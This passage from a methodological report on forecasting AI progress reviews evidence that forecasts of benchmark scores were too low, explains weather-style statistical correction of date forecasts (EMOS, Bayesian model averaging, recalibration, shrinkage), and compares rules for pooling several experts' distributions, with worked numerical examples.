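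LEAP's open benchmark questions have a similar bias. A record score can only rise, so before the deadline a forecast can be shown to be too low but not too high. LiveCodeBench Pro attracted attention because its record had already passed the median forecast. A fair count of forecasts that were too low and too high has to wait for the deadlines and include every benchmark in the survey. No official accuracy scores for LEAP seem to have appeared yet.

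The records are also not independent evidence of a general tendency. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contests and the XPT, and most of the surprises, from reading tests to Olympiad problems, come from the rapid improvement of language models.

The 2016 survey is the best counterexample, because Levermore scored all 32 tasks, whether or not AI had achieved them, and found that about as many had been achieved as expected. This evidence is not decisive, because his range for the number achieved went up to 15 and he stopped counting in February 2023. Progress was slower than expected in robotics and game playing, so a survey made up mostly of those tasks would have made AI progress look slower than forecast.

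Forecasters have underestimated language models on academic and programming tests since at least 2021. It is much less certain that they predict dates that are too late for AI in general, and there is almost no evidence yet on their forecasts of adoption. An organiser who moves every forecast date earlier by the same factor would be assuming that the errors found on mathematics and coding benchmarks also apply to robots and self-driving taxis.

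## Correcting forecasts with statistical post-processing

If a panel's past forecasts have mostly been too late, an organiser may want to correct its new forecasts before anyone uses them. Weather services make this kind of correction, which meteorologists call *post-processing*, every day. They compare old forecasts with what happened, fit a formula to the errors and apply it to the next forecast. The formulas can be adapted to forecasts of dates quite easily, but the organiser has far fewer outcomes to fit them to than a weather service does.

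### Biased and too narrow

A weather service runs its computer model several times from slightly different starting conditions. The runs form an *ensemble*, and the more they disagree, the less certain the forecast should be. Ensembles tend to be biased, for example too cold for a certain valley. They also tend to be too narrow, meaning that the runs agree more closely than the forecast's accuracy justifies.

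Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, compared five-run temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest with the actual temperatures. If the runs were calibrated, the actual temperature would be equally likely to fall in any of six positions: below all five runs, in one of the four gaps between them, or above them all. It would therefore fall between the lowest and highest runs about 67% of the time, but it did so only 29% of the time. The runs started from different conditions but used the same weather model, so they left out much of the uncertainty about the model itself.

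### Ensemble model output statistics

The same group proposed a simple correction called *ensemble model output statistics*, or EMOS. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, replace the ensemble with a normal curve:

N(a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, c + dS²)

The m runs are X₁ to Xₘ, and S² is their variance. The first expression is the mean of the new forecast, and the second is its variance. The coefficients a and b correct the bias and give more weight to the more useful runs. The coefficient c sets a minimum uncertainty even when all the runs agree, and d determines how much the forecast widens when they disagree.

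A computer adjusts the coefficients until the formula's curves have the lowest possible average CRPS over the runs and outcomes from the most recent 40 days. Gneiting and colleagues call this *minimum CRPS estimation*. The next day's runs then go into the fitted formula, and the 40-day window moves forward a day.

On 25 May 2000, the fit for air pressure gave c = 5.74 and d = 0. Over the previous 40 days, the disagreement between runs had been almost no help in predicting the size of the error, so the forecast's standard deviation was √5.74, or 2.4 millibars, however far apart the runs were. In about 28% of the pressure forecasts, EMOS gave a narrower range than the raw ensemble. Its central forecasts had a typical error 9% smaller than that of an ensemble corrected only for bias.

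The method is still widely used. ECMWF, the European weather centre, tried several ways of calibrating its forecasts for individual stations and got the best results from EMOS for every weather variable.

### Bayesian model averaging

*Bayesian model averaging*, or BMA, can give a curve with several peaks, whereas EMOS always gives a curve with one. Raftery and colleagues first correct each run's bias with a straight-line fit to past outcomes. They then draw a normal curve around each corrected run and average the curves, weighting each by the estimated probability that its run is the best of the five. An iterative procedure finds the weights and the width of the curves that make the past outcomes most likely. A final step adjusts the width to minimise the CRPS.

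In one forecast for Packwood, Washington, three runs gave about 291 kelvin and two gave about 284. The Bayesian model averaging (BMA) forecast had a peak near each group. The actual temperature, 292.6 kelvin, was above all five runs but inside BMA's 90% range.

The weights depend on more than accuracy. One of the five runs had the third-smallest error but a weight of only 0.03, because it nearly always agreed with two better runs and so added little to them.

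Raw ensembles are too narrow because they include only the variance between the runs, while a BMA forecast adds the variance around the best run. BMA ranges meant to hold two thirds of temperatures held 66.9% of them. They were 5.3 degrees wide on average, compared with 2.5 for the raw ensemble and 17.2 for a range based only on the season's temperatures.

### Mapping stated probabilities to observed ones

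A third approach needs no ensemble, so it suits a single human forecaster. The organiser checks how often events given a certain probability happened, and replaces that probability with the observed frequency. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (Vannitsem, Bremnes and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that does this at a series of thresholds, such as temperatures above 0°C and above 1°C.

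With few outcomes, a smooth map is safer than a separate correction for every probability. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* gives a common one, in which p is the stated probability and t the corrected one:

log[t/(1 − t)] = γ log[p/(1 − p)] + τ

Here τ shifts every probability in the same direction, and γ moves them away from 50% if it is above 1 and towards 50% if it is below 1. Suppose half of the events forecast at 30% happened. With γ = 1, turning 30% into 50% requires τ = 0.85, which also turns 10% into 21% and 60% into 78%.

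*A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) reports a mathematical result that casts doubt on correcting probabilities in this way. One difficulty is that the corrected probabilities may not add up to 100%. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a capability will arrive in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and 10% for later, the map above turns these into 50%, 50%, 50% and 21%, which add up to 171%. For dates, the organiser can avoid this by fitting the map to cumulative probabilities and applying it only to them. In this example, the cumulative probabilities of 30%, 60% and 90% become 50%, 78% and 95%, and the probabilities for the separate periods still add up to 100%.

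*Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) extends the idea to whole distributions. For each past question, the organiser records the value of the forecast's CDF at the date the event occurred. If half of these values are below 25%, then half of the events came before the stated 25% date, so the organiser relabels the 25% date in new forecasts as the median.

### Minimum CRPS or maximum likelihood

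The traditional way to fit such formulas is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the coefficients that make the past outcomes most probable, and so give the best average log score on past cases. Gneiting and colleagues preferred the CRPS because a few badly missed forecasts can dominate the log score. In their temperature forecasts, ranges meant to contain 66.7% of outcomes contained 72.7% after a maximum-likelihood fit and 68.6% after a minimum-CRPS fit, and the minimum-CRPS ranges were 8% narrower.

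Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, traced the difference to the assumed shape of the curve. They compared the two methods on temperature forecasts for 11 places in central Europe. The two fits disagreed with normal curves, but nearly agreed with a family of curves that allowed more extreme errors, which also gave better calibrated forecasts. A gap between the two fits therefore suggests that the curve has the wrong tails. In simulations where the assumed shape was correct, maximum likelihood was slightly more precise.

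For AI dates, maximum likelihood has a practical advantage because it needs no extra weighting to include questions whose events have not happened yet. The choice of method matters much less than the small number of outcomes.

### Do better forecasts still need correcting?

*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared wind-speed forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensembles at 9,246 stations over five months. The raw AI forecasts were substantially worse than the physics-based ones. Post-processing improved both and removed much of the gap. EMOS, which has only four coefficients, beat a more flexible post-processing method on most measures.

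A poor raw score can thus come from an error that is easy to correct. A panel whose dates are always too late may still know which capabilities will come first, and correcting the dates would preserve that knowledge. But Vannitsem and colleagues warn that no statistical method can go beyond the information in the forecasts it starts from.

### One shift and one stretch

EMOS fits eight numbers to a five-run ensemble, which is too many for most collections of date forecasts. Two are enough to correct the faults described above. If m is the stated median and q any stated quantile, both in years from the forecast, the corrected quantile is

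q′ = k · m · (q/m)ᵇ

The *shift* k multiplies every date, so k = 0.65 moves A's median from 4 years to 2.6. The *stretch* b changes the width, and values above 1 widen the distribution. In logarithms the formula is a straight line, like the mean in EMOS:

ln q′ = ln k + ln m + b(ln q − ln m)

Because the correction uses logarithms, it never produces a date in the past. It also treats arrival in half the forecast time and arrival in twice the forecast time as errors of equal size in opposite directions. If a forecaster has given a separate probability of "never", the organiser should correct only the dates, because a record of arrival times can't show whether that probability was right.

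### Five events

Suppose five events that a panel forecast in earlier surveys took 0.5, 0.4, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.8 times as long as the median forecast. Four of the five happened sooner than forecast, so the panel seems to overestimate how long events will take.

The logarithms of these ratios are −0.69, −0.92, 0.18, −0.51 and −0.22. Their mean is −0.43, which gives k = e^(−0.43) = 0.65. Their standard deviation is also 0.43, so the standard error of the mean is 0.43/√5, or 0.19. With five cases, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, from −0.96 to 0.10. Exponentiating these limits gives an interval for k of 0.38 to 1.10.

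The data are therefore consistent with k = 1, which means no correction, and also with cutting the panel's dates by more than half. Fitting by minimum CRPS gives k = 0.64 instead of 0.65, a trivial difference compared with that range.

The stretch is just as uncertain. If all five forecasts had outer quartiles a factor of 2 from the median, like A's, the logarithms should have a standard deviation of 1.03. Their actual standard deviation is 0.43, which suggests that b = 0.42 and that the forecasts should be much narrower. But the 95% interval for b runs from 0.25 to 1.19, so five events are far too few to justify narrowing a panel's forecasts.

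### Shrinking the correction

Organisers don't have to choose between the full correction and none. They can move part of the way, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. Let s be the standard error of the estimated shift and u the typical size of the shift that the organiser expected before seeing the data, both in logarithms. The share of the estimated shift to apply is

w = u²/(u² + s²)

If the organiser thinks most panels are within about 20% of the right dates, u is about 0.19, the same as s. The share is then one half, so the shift is −0.22 instead of −0.43, and k is 0.81.

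The half correction is a compromise between correcting too much and correcting too little. If the true factor is between 0.90 and 1.12, leaving the dates unchanged gives the smallest expected squared error in log time. The half correction is best between 0.72 and 0.90, and the full correction is best below 0.72. The same holds in reverse for panels whose dates are too early. An interval from 0.38 to 1.10 includes values in all three ranges, and the half correction does reasonably well in each.

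The organiser can also leave out one event at a time, estimate the shift from the other four and test it on the one left out. In the example, the average squared error falls from 0.33 without a correction to 0.23 with either the full or the half correction. However, the test uses only events that have already happened.

### Adding the open questions

Suppose the panel also forecast three events that still haven't happened, and the time since the forecasts is already 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 times the median wait the panel predicted for them. Leaving these events out biases the correction, just as it biases scores.

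The fit can include open questions through the probability that the corrected forecast leaves for later dates. With f for the corrected density and F for the corrected CDF, the organiser chooses k and b to maximise

Σ ln f(xᵢ) over events that happened + Σ ln[1 − F(cⱼ)] over open questions,

where xᵢ is an arrival time and cⱼ is the time that has passed so far. This is the log score with a cut-off, applied to past questions. A spreadsheet's solver can do the calculation.

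With the three open questions included, k rises from 0.65 to 0.94 and b from 0.42 to about 0.6. Most of the apparent lateness came from counting only the events that had arrived. Here is what each correction would do to A's quartiles:

| Correction | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Full shift, five events | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Full shift and stretch, five events | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
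| Half shift, five events | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Full shift, open questions included | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.5 |

### When past errors stop being a guide

All of these methods assume that future errors will resemble past ones. Weather services break this assumption whenever they upgrade a model. Vannitsem and colleagues describe two responses. A service can run the new model on old starting conditions to produce a fresh set of past forecasts to learn from, or it can fit the correction only to recent cases, though the correction may then work badly for a while after an upgrade.

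Human panels can't use the first option, because people can't forecast 2023 again without knowing what happened. The second leaves very little data. Gneiting and colleagues found that their pressure forecasts improved sharply as the training window grew to 30 days and slowly got worse beyond 45, probably because the model's biases changed with the seasons. Their 40-day window held roughly 6,000 observations. A panel forecasting AI may need years to collect 40 outcomes, and both its members and the pace of AI progress change in that time.

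### How many outcomes are enough

If the logarithms of the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.43, as in the example, the organiser needs about 80 independent outcomes to estimate the shift to within 10%, or about 450 if the forecasts are as uncertain as A's. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* derives a similar rule, in which confidence in a correction's benefit grows with the square root of the number of cases, so doubling that confidence takes four times as many outcomes.

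Adding forecasters doesn't solve the problem. If 50 people answer the same 20 questions, the organiser has 1,000 forecasts but only 20 outcomes, and an interval that treats the 1,000 errors as independent would be far too narrow.

AI outcomes are also correlated. If the errors on any two of the 20 questions have a correlation of 0.3, the average error is only as precise as one from three independent questions:

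20/(1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 3

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of questions would provide no more information than 3.3 independent ones. Outcomes from different fields and years therefore help more than another batch of coding benchmarks.

### Which questions belong together

Meteorologists can fit a separate correction for each station or one for a whole region. Kocsis and Baran explain that separate corrections are usually better if each station has enough data, and that a regional correction needs a much shorter record but suits only areas that are fairly alike. A compromise is to group similar stations and fit one correction per group.

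The same choice arises with AI. Suppose language capabilities take 0.5 times as long to arrive as forecast, and robotics capabilities take 1.3 times as long. With equal numbers of each, the common shift multiplies all forecast times by 0.81. This improves the language forecasts, which were twice as long as they should have been. But it worsens the robotics forecasts, which were already somewhat too short, and robotics capabilities now take 1.6 times as long as the corrected forecast. A panel with 20 outcomes has too little data to estimate shifts for many groups, so it is reasonable to estimate one for each of two or three broad groups and shrink them towards each other.

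### Whether to move every date earlier

The record of AI forecasts doesn't justify moving every date earlier. As the Forecasting Research Institute's results on AI and climate technology showed, the direction of the error depends on the subject. The strongest evidence that forecasters predict AI progress too late comes from forecasts of benchmark scores on fixed dates. This evidence supports correcting score forecasts, but to correct forecast dates, the organiser also has to assume how fast scores rise.

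Levermore's rescoring of the 2016 survey is the nearest thing to a test of statistical correction on AI dates. He tried shifting all the dates together, and every such shift made the score worse. Giving each task the forecast for another task chosen at random also worsened the Brier score, from 0.19 to 0.31, so the order of the researchers' dates was informative. A common shift would have kept that order but made the dates less accurate. This is only one survey, scored with rounded probabilities, but it is direct evidence against a uniform correction.

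Correcting forecasts of distant dates requires even more caution. If a panel surveyed in 2026 gives a median of 2050, multiplying the 24-year wait by 0.65 moves the median to about 2042. But the five events used to estimate that factor might all be benchmark results from the past three years, and they don't show that the panel makes the same proportional error over 24 years.

A modest correction can still be sensible for a new question that closely resembles the old ones, such as the next threshold on a similar benchmark. The organiser should shrink the correction towards zero, fit it to unresolved questions as well as resolved ones, and publish the original forecast beside the corrected one.

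### Tests on human forecasts

Recalibration has improved people's probability forecasts for yes/no events. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014) corrected individual judgments with a two-parameter function and then combined them. Their best version, which let corrections differ between people, had a Brier score 28% better than simple averaging and outperformed it on 85% of the problems. Part of that gain comes from how they combined the forecasts, so it overstates what correction alone would achieve.

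Work on whole distributions is rarer. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, note that earlier research had concentrated on yes/no forecasts. They developed a correction with one adjustable number and illustrated it with the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. This is closer to what an AI panel needs, because it adjusts a complete distribution and needs little data to fit. But most AI capabilities arrive only once, so an AI panel usually lacks the repeated outcomes that economic surveys get by asking the same questions every quarter.

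Nobody seems to have published a study that fits a correction to one set of AI date forecasts and tests it on another. The closest example among AI forecasts of any kind is the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by track record and also made the forecast more extreme. Its results were mixed, and because it made both changes together, they don't show the effect of either one.

LEAP or Metaculus could test the correction properly with the data they collect. They would choose the formula in advance, fit it to questions asked before a certain date, and score both the original and the corrected forecasts on later questions, including those still open once those resolve.

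### Paying forecasters for what they said

An organiser who corrects forecasts should still score and pay people on their original answers. Suppose forecaster A believes the median is 4 years and knows that the organiser will multiply the reported figure by 0.65 before scoring it. A then does best by reporting 4/0.65, or about 6.2 years, which cancels the correction and misstates what A believes.

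If events take 2.6 years when A believes they will take 4, the organiser divides 2.6 by the reported 6.2 and gets a new correction factor of 0.42 for the next round. A then reports 9.5 years so that the corrected forecast is still 4. A's reports move further from A's beliefs each time the organiser updates the correction.

Forecasters may also adjust without any such incentive. If a panel learns that its forecast dates were too late and shortens its median from 4 years to 2.6, a correction learned from the old forecasts would shorten it again, to 1.7. Because feedback and post-processing can correct the same error, an organiser who uses both has to re-estimate the correction from forecasts made after the feedback. Until enough of those forecasts have resolved, it is safer to shrink the old correction further or drop it.

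## Combining several forecasters' distributions

A panel produces one distribution per member, and most readers want a single one. An organiser can average the members' probabilities, average their dates, take the middle answer, or give more weight to members with good records. These methods often give similar median dates but can give very different chances of an early or late arrival.

### Four rules applied to A, B and C

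The *linear pool* averages the forecasters' probabilities at each date:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

The linear pool's weights are positive and add up to 1, and organisers usually make them equal. A, B and C give 39%, 65% and 12% for arrival by year 3, so the linear pool with equal weights gives 39%. The *median* takes the middle probability at each date. A's curve lies between B's and C's everywhere, so the median is A's curve.

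*Quantile averaging* averages the forecasters' dates at each probability level. The three forecasters' 25% dates are 2, 1 and 5 years away, which average 2.7 years. Averaging the logarithms of these times instead gives 2.2 years and keeps one very late date from dominating.

The *geometric mean of odds* converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root. For year 3 the odds are 0.64, 1.89 and 0.14. Their geometric mean is 0.55, which converts back to a probability of 35%.

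| Rule | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date | By year 3 | Quantile scores if the event comes in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.9 | 4.3 | 9.9 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Median | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 39% | 2.0 |
| Quantile averaging, years | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29% | 3.2 |
| Quantile averaging, log time | 2.2 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 36% | 2.3 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.2 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 35% | 2.2 |

Quantile averaging in log time keeps the standard deviation of 1.03 that all three forecasts have. The linear pool is wider because it also includes the disagreement between forecasters. Its variance is 1.49, the sum of the variance within each forecast (1.06) and the variance between the three medians (0.43). This gives a standard deviation of 1.22, about 19% larger than with quantile averaging.

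### What averaging gains

The members' own quantile scores average 4.2 years, so every rule in the table beats the average member. B's own score of 1.25 years beats every rule, but nobody knew beforehand that B would be closest.

For the Brier score at a single date, the gain has an exact size. If the members' probabilities are pᵢ, their average is p̄ and the outcome is o, then

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − variance of the pᵢ.

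For arrival by year 3, the members' average Brier score is 0.42 and the variance of their probabilities is 0.05. The linear pool's score is the difference, 0.37. Because variance is never negative, the pool can never do worse than the average member, and it gains most when members disagree. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all dates, so the same guarantee holds for it. Taylor and Meng (2023) prove in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that quantile averaging also never has a worse CRPS than the average member.

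The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that the XPT's median forecast was more accurate than an individual's by about one standard deviation. If accuracy scores follow a bell curve, a participant one standard deviation better than average beats 84% of the others. This supports combining forecasts, but it doesn't show that the median works better than other ways of combining them.

### One doubter on the panel

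The rules treat "never" very differently. Suppose again that A gives "never" a 20% chance, while B and C give it none.

The linear pool gives "never" a third of A's 20%, or about 7%. The median gives it 0%, because B's and C's curves both rise to 100%. The geometric mean of odds also gives it 0%, because B's and C's odds grow without limit at late dates and outweigh A's. Quantile averaging gives "never" the full 20%, because A has no date for any probability above 80%, which leaves the panel with no average date there either.

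Only the linear pool reflects how many members doubt that the event will ever happen and how strongly they doubt it. An organiser who prefers another rule for dates can still average the members' probabilities of "never" separately, then use the preferred rule to combine the dates they give assuming the event happens.

### Why calibrated forecasters make a miscalibrated pool

Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that a linear pool of two different calibrated distributions is never calibrated itself, and Ranjan and Gneiting proved the equivalent for yes/no forecasts in 2010. Gneiting and Ranjan's *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extended the result to any number of forecasters and showed that the pool is too wide.

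The proof looks at the value of each forecaster's CDF at the date the event actually happened. Call this value Zᵢ. If a forecaster is calibrated, Zᵢ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 over many questions, which gives it a variance of 1/12. The pool's value is the weighted average of the members' values, so

Var(Z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) ≤ 1/12.

The two sides are equal only if all members always have the same value, meaning they never disagree. Otherwise the pool's values cluster around the middle, as the total of two dice clusters around 7, and too few events arrive before the pool's 10% date or after its 90% date.

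The theorem requires positive weights and calibrated forecasters who sometimes disagree. The forecasters don't have to be independent, but the size of the fault depends on how much their knowledge overlaps.

A model used in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025) shows how much too wide a combined distribution can be. The logarithm of the waiting time is the sum of three independent parts, each with variance v in the simplest version. One forecaster knows only the first part, the other knows only the second, and nobody knows the third. Each honestly reports a distribution with variance 2v. The average of their central estimates has an error variance of only 1.5v, but the linear pool has a variance of 2.5v on average, so its 50% range would contain about 62% of outcomes. Quantile averaging keeps the variance at 2v,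 which is still too large, and its 50% range would contain 56%. Someone who knew the first two parts could report a variance of v.

A pool that is too wide can still be the best forecast available. Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three calibrated forecasters who each had some shared and some private information. The linear pool's average log score was −1.92, while the best of the three forecasters scored −1.99.

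### The beta-transformed pool

The repair that Gneiting and Ranjan recommend passes the pooled probability through one more curve:

G(t) = B( w₁F₁(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t); α, β )

B is the CDF of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If both are 1, the forecast doesn't change. Equal values above 1 move probabilities away from 50% and narrow the forecast, while equal values below 1 widen it. Unequal values also shift the forecast earlier or later.

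With α = β = 1.5, a pooled probability of 10% becomes 5%, 25% becomes 20%, and 50% doesn't change. For A, B and C, this moves the pool's quartiles from 1.9, 4.3 and 9.9 years to about 2.2, 4.3 and 8.3. Gneiting and Ranjan estimated values close to 1.5 in their simulation and in a study of temperature forecasts for Seattle. In the simulation, the beta pool was almost perfectly calibrated and raised the log score from −1.92 to −1.89.

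They estimated these parameters from 500 past cases in each study. Cunen and colleagues compared larger and smaller numbers of cases. With 1,000 past cases, the beta pool was calibrated and generally scored better than the linear pool. With 20, it overfit chance patterns in the data and became too narrow. When there were only 20 cases and one source was much better than the other, every combination did worse than the better source alone.

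They then tried the methods on a real date question, when the first hard frost of autumn would come at 103 places in and around Norway. They had two forecasts, one issued a month before the other, and 19 past years to learn from. These are the average scores, a version of the CRPS for which lower is better:

| Forecast | After correcting each source | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Better source alone | 0.0748 | 0.0941 |
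| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.0747 | 0.0918 |
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 0.0723 | 0.0837 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.0760 | 0.0745 |

When the researchers had first corrected each source with the usual meteorological methods, the simple linear pool did best and the beta pool did slightly worse than the better source. Without those corrections, the beta pool did best by a wide margin because it could correct the sources' biases itself. An AI panel is in a worse position than the researchers were in either case, because it rarely has 19 comparable outcomes. An organiser with fewer could still assume a value for α and β, such as 1.2, but that would mean guessing how calibrated the members are and how much their knowledge overlaps.

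### The case for averaging dates

Quantile averaging, which needs no past data, gives the same mean as the linear pool and a smaller variance, as Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler showed in 2013. If the forecasters' distributions all have the same shape and differ only in location and width, the average keeps that shape. Taylor and Meng report that the three researchers found support for quantile averaging in surveys of professional economic forecasters.

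Results from other fields are mixed. According to Taylor and Meng, two studies of electricity prices favoured averaging probabilities, a third favoured averaging quantiles, and a study of wave heights found little difference. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has collected expert forecasts from many fields, advises against averaging quantiles. In his data, averaging probabilities was noticeably more accurate, and averaging quantiles tended to understate the uncertainty.

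Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between the linear pool, which averages the CDF curves vertically, and quantile averaging, which averages them horizontally. They average along a slanted line and choose its slope using past scores, which again requires past outcomes.

Quantile averaging works poorly when a panel splits into camps. Suppose one forecaster is sure that a capability will arrive between 2028 and 2030, and another is sure it will arrive between 2058 and 2060. Quantile averaging puts the whole forecast between 2043 and 2045, a period when both consider arrival impossible. The linear pool instead gives 50% to each forecaster's original period. Averaging dates makes sense when members hold similar views with some random error, but camps like these usually disagree about how AI progress works, and then at least one camp is wrong.

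### When the extra width helps

The theorem about the linear pool assumes that the pooled forecasters are calibrated, and many experts are not. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts, given as 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, by 526 experts in 49 studies. The outcomes fell too often at the very low and very high ends of the experts' distributions, which means the ranges were far too narrow.

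When members are overconfident, the linear pool's extra width becomes an advantage. Suppose each member claims a standard deviation of 1.03 in log time, but outcomes on questions like the one A, B and C answered differ from the panel's central forecast with a standard deviation of 1.22. The linear pool then has about the right width, while the 50% range from quantile averaging would contain only about 43% of outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan think this effect helps explain why the linear pool has done well in so many applications.

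But the linear pool's extra width comes from disagreement between forecasters, which may have little to do with how overconfident they are. If A, B and C all gave A's quartiles, the pool would add no width, however overconfident they were. Errors that all the forecasters share also add no width, because they don't cause disagreement.

The choice between the two rules therefore depends on who is on the panel. Trained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were only slightly overconfident on short-term yes/no questions, so a linear pool of similar forecasters' distributions may well be too wide. Specialists who have never seen their forecasts scored are more likely to resemble the experts in Cooke's data. Too few date questions have resolved to tell which of these groups a panel of AI experts resembles.

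### Mean and median in the 2023 survey

Past surveys by AI Impacts used the linear pool, and Adamczewski used the median when he reanalysed the 2023 survey. His headline dates can't show how much this matters, because he also merged the questions about tasks and occupations and changed the curves. Setting the means of the raw fixed-years answers beside the medians given earlier shows the effect more cleanly:

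| Event | Years from 2023 | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 10 | 18% | 10% |
| All tasks | 20 | 35% | 30% |
| All tasks | 40 | 55% | 50% |
| All occupations | 10 | 6% | 0% |
| All occupations | 20 | 12% | 2% |
| All occupations | 50 | 25% | 10% |

Choosing between the mean and the median makes a moderate difference for tasks, but for full automation of occupations within 20 years, the mean is six times the median. Most respondents gave this almost no chance, while about 15% gave it a 30% chance or more. Those high probabilities raise the mean, but the median would be the same if that minority had all said 3%.

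An agency that has to prepare for early arrival should be wary of a median of 0%, which hides that some experts see a real risk. The mean reflects those experts' forecasts, but a few people who misread the question can distort it.

In Adamczewski's curves, the median is below the mean at early dates and above it at late dates, so the median gives a narrower forecast. For all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many respondents' curves are near zero and many others are near 100%, so the median can jump from one group to the other if a few people change their minds.

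Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because taking the middle probability at each date gives the same curve as taking the middle date at each probability. He suspected that someone had proved this, and Taylor and Meng credit the result to Hora and colleagues (2013). Hora and colleagues also found that a median of calibrated forecasts is too wide, though less so than the linear pool.

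The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from dozens of teams, also changed its method for combining them. According to Taylor and Meng, it began by averaging quantiles, switched to the median in July 2020, and moved to a weighted average of quantiles in November 2021.

### Zeros, ones and the geometric mean of odds

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds because it is more sensitive to very small probabilities than the arithmetic mean. Adamczewski compares a panel whose two members give 1% and 10% with one whose members give 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

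The geometric mean of odds couldn't be used on the survey because too many of the probabilities were 0 or 1. At almost any date, many respondents' fitted curves are so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly those values, and many people entered 0% or 100% directly. A single 0% makes the product of the odds zero and a single 100% makes it infinite, however many people disagree. If the panel contains both, the product is undefined.

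The usual fix is to replace extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends heavily on the replacement chosen. If half of a panel says 10% and the other half says 0%, replacing the zeros with 1% gives a combined forecast of 3.2%, and replacing them with 0.1% gives 1.0%. Adamczewski tried several limits on the probabilities in the survey data. The geometric mean of odds was close to the ordinary mean when he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered those above 90% to 90%. He considers such limits far too tight, since the survey included questions about people's 10% and 90% dates.

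People who enter a zero on a survey form often mean "very unlikely" rather than "impossible". An organiser who wants to use this rule should ask them to choose between, say, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 before accepting a zero.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

LEAP also uses a linear pool, with equal weight on each expert's fitted curve, to show the full range of expert opinion. Murphy and colleagues then split the pool's variance in two:

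total variance = average variance within forecasts + variance between the forecasts' means

Across all questions that asked for quantiles, disagreement between experts makes up 51% of the total, and uncertainty within their own forecasts makes up the other 49%. For A, B and C in log time, disagreement makes up 29%.

The fraction of forecast variance that comes from disagreement among forecasters depends on the question and the horizon. In forecasts of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist, it rises from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030. In forecasts of the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, it is 59% for 2030.

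A range is misleading if it leaves out either the experts' individual uncertainty or the disagreement between them. For work hours in 2030, the median of the experts' 25% quantiles is 9% and the median of their 75% quantiles is 28%. The middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, which is over 40% wider. Pooling changes the median much less. For self-driving vehicles' share of ride-hailing trips in 2030, the pooled median is 19.2%, compared with the median expert's 20%.

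Finding out why experts disagree, for example by having them exchange arguments, may improve the forecast if most of the variance lies between them. More discussion will probably change little if most of the variance lies within their individual forecasts, because the experts then agree that the question is uncertain.

### Weighting people by performance

Cooke's *Classical Model* gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers to these questions or will soon learn them. Each expert usually answers about ten, giving 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each.

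If an expert is calibrated, the shares of outcomes in the four ranges between and outside those quantiles should be p = (5%, 45%, 45%, 5%). The model compares them with the actual shares s over n questions by calculating

2n Σⱼ sⱼ ln(sⱼ/pⱼ)

and turns the result into an accuracy score, which is the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A separate information score rewards narrow distributions. The final forecast is a linear pool whose weights depend on both scores, but mostly on accuracy, because Nane and Cooke find that information scores vary much less between experts.

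The accuracy score falls steeply as more outcomes lie outside an expert's ranges. Suppose the outcomes of ten questions fall evenly on both sides of an expert's medians. The score is 0.83 if two outcomes lie outside the expert's 90% ranges, 0.10 if four do, and 0.002 if six do. Badly overconfident experts therefore get almost no weight, but the weights are also sensitive to luck. An expert whose 90% ranges contain 70% of outcomes in the long run has a 38% chance of missing two or fewer of ten, and a 35% chance of missing four or more. Two equally skilled experts could easily end up with weights that differ by a factor of eight. Nane and Cooke accept that the score can detect only large differences with so few questions, but say that large differences are common.

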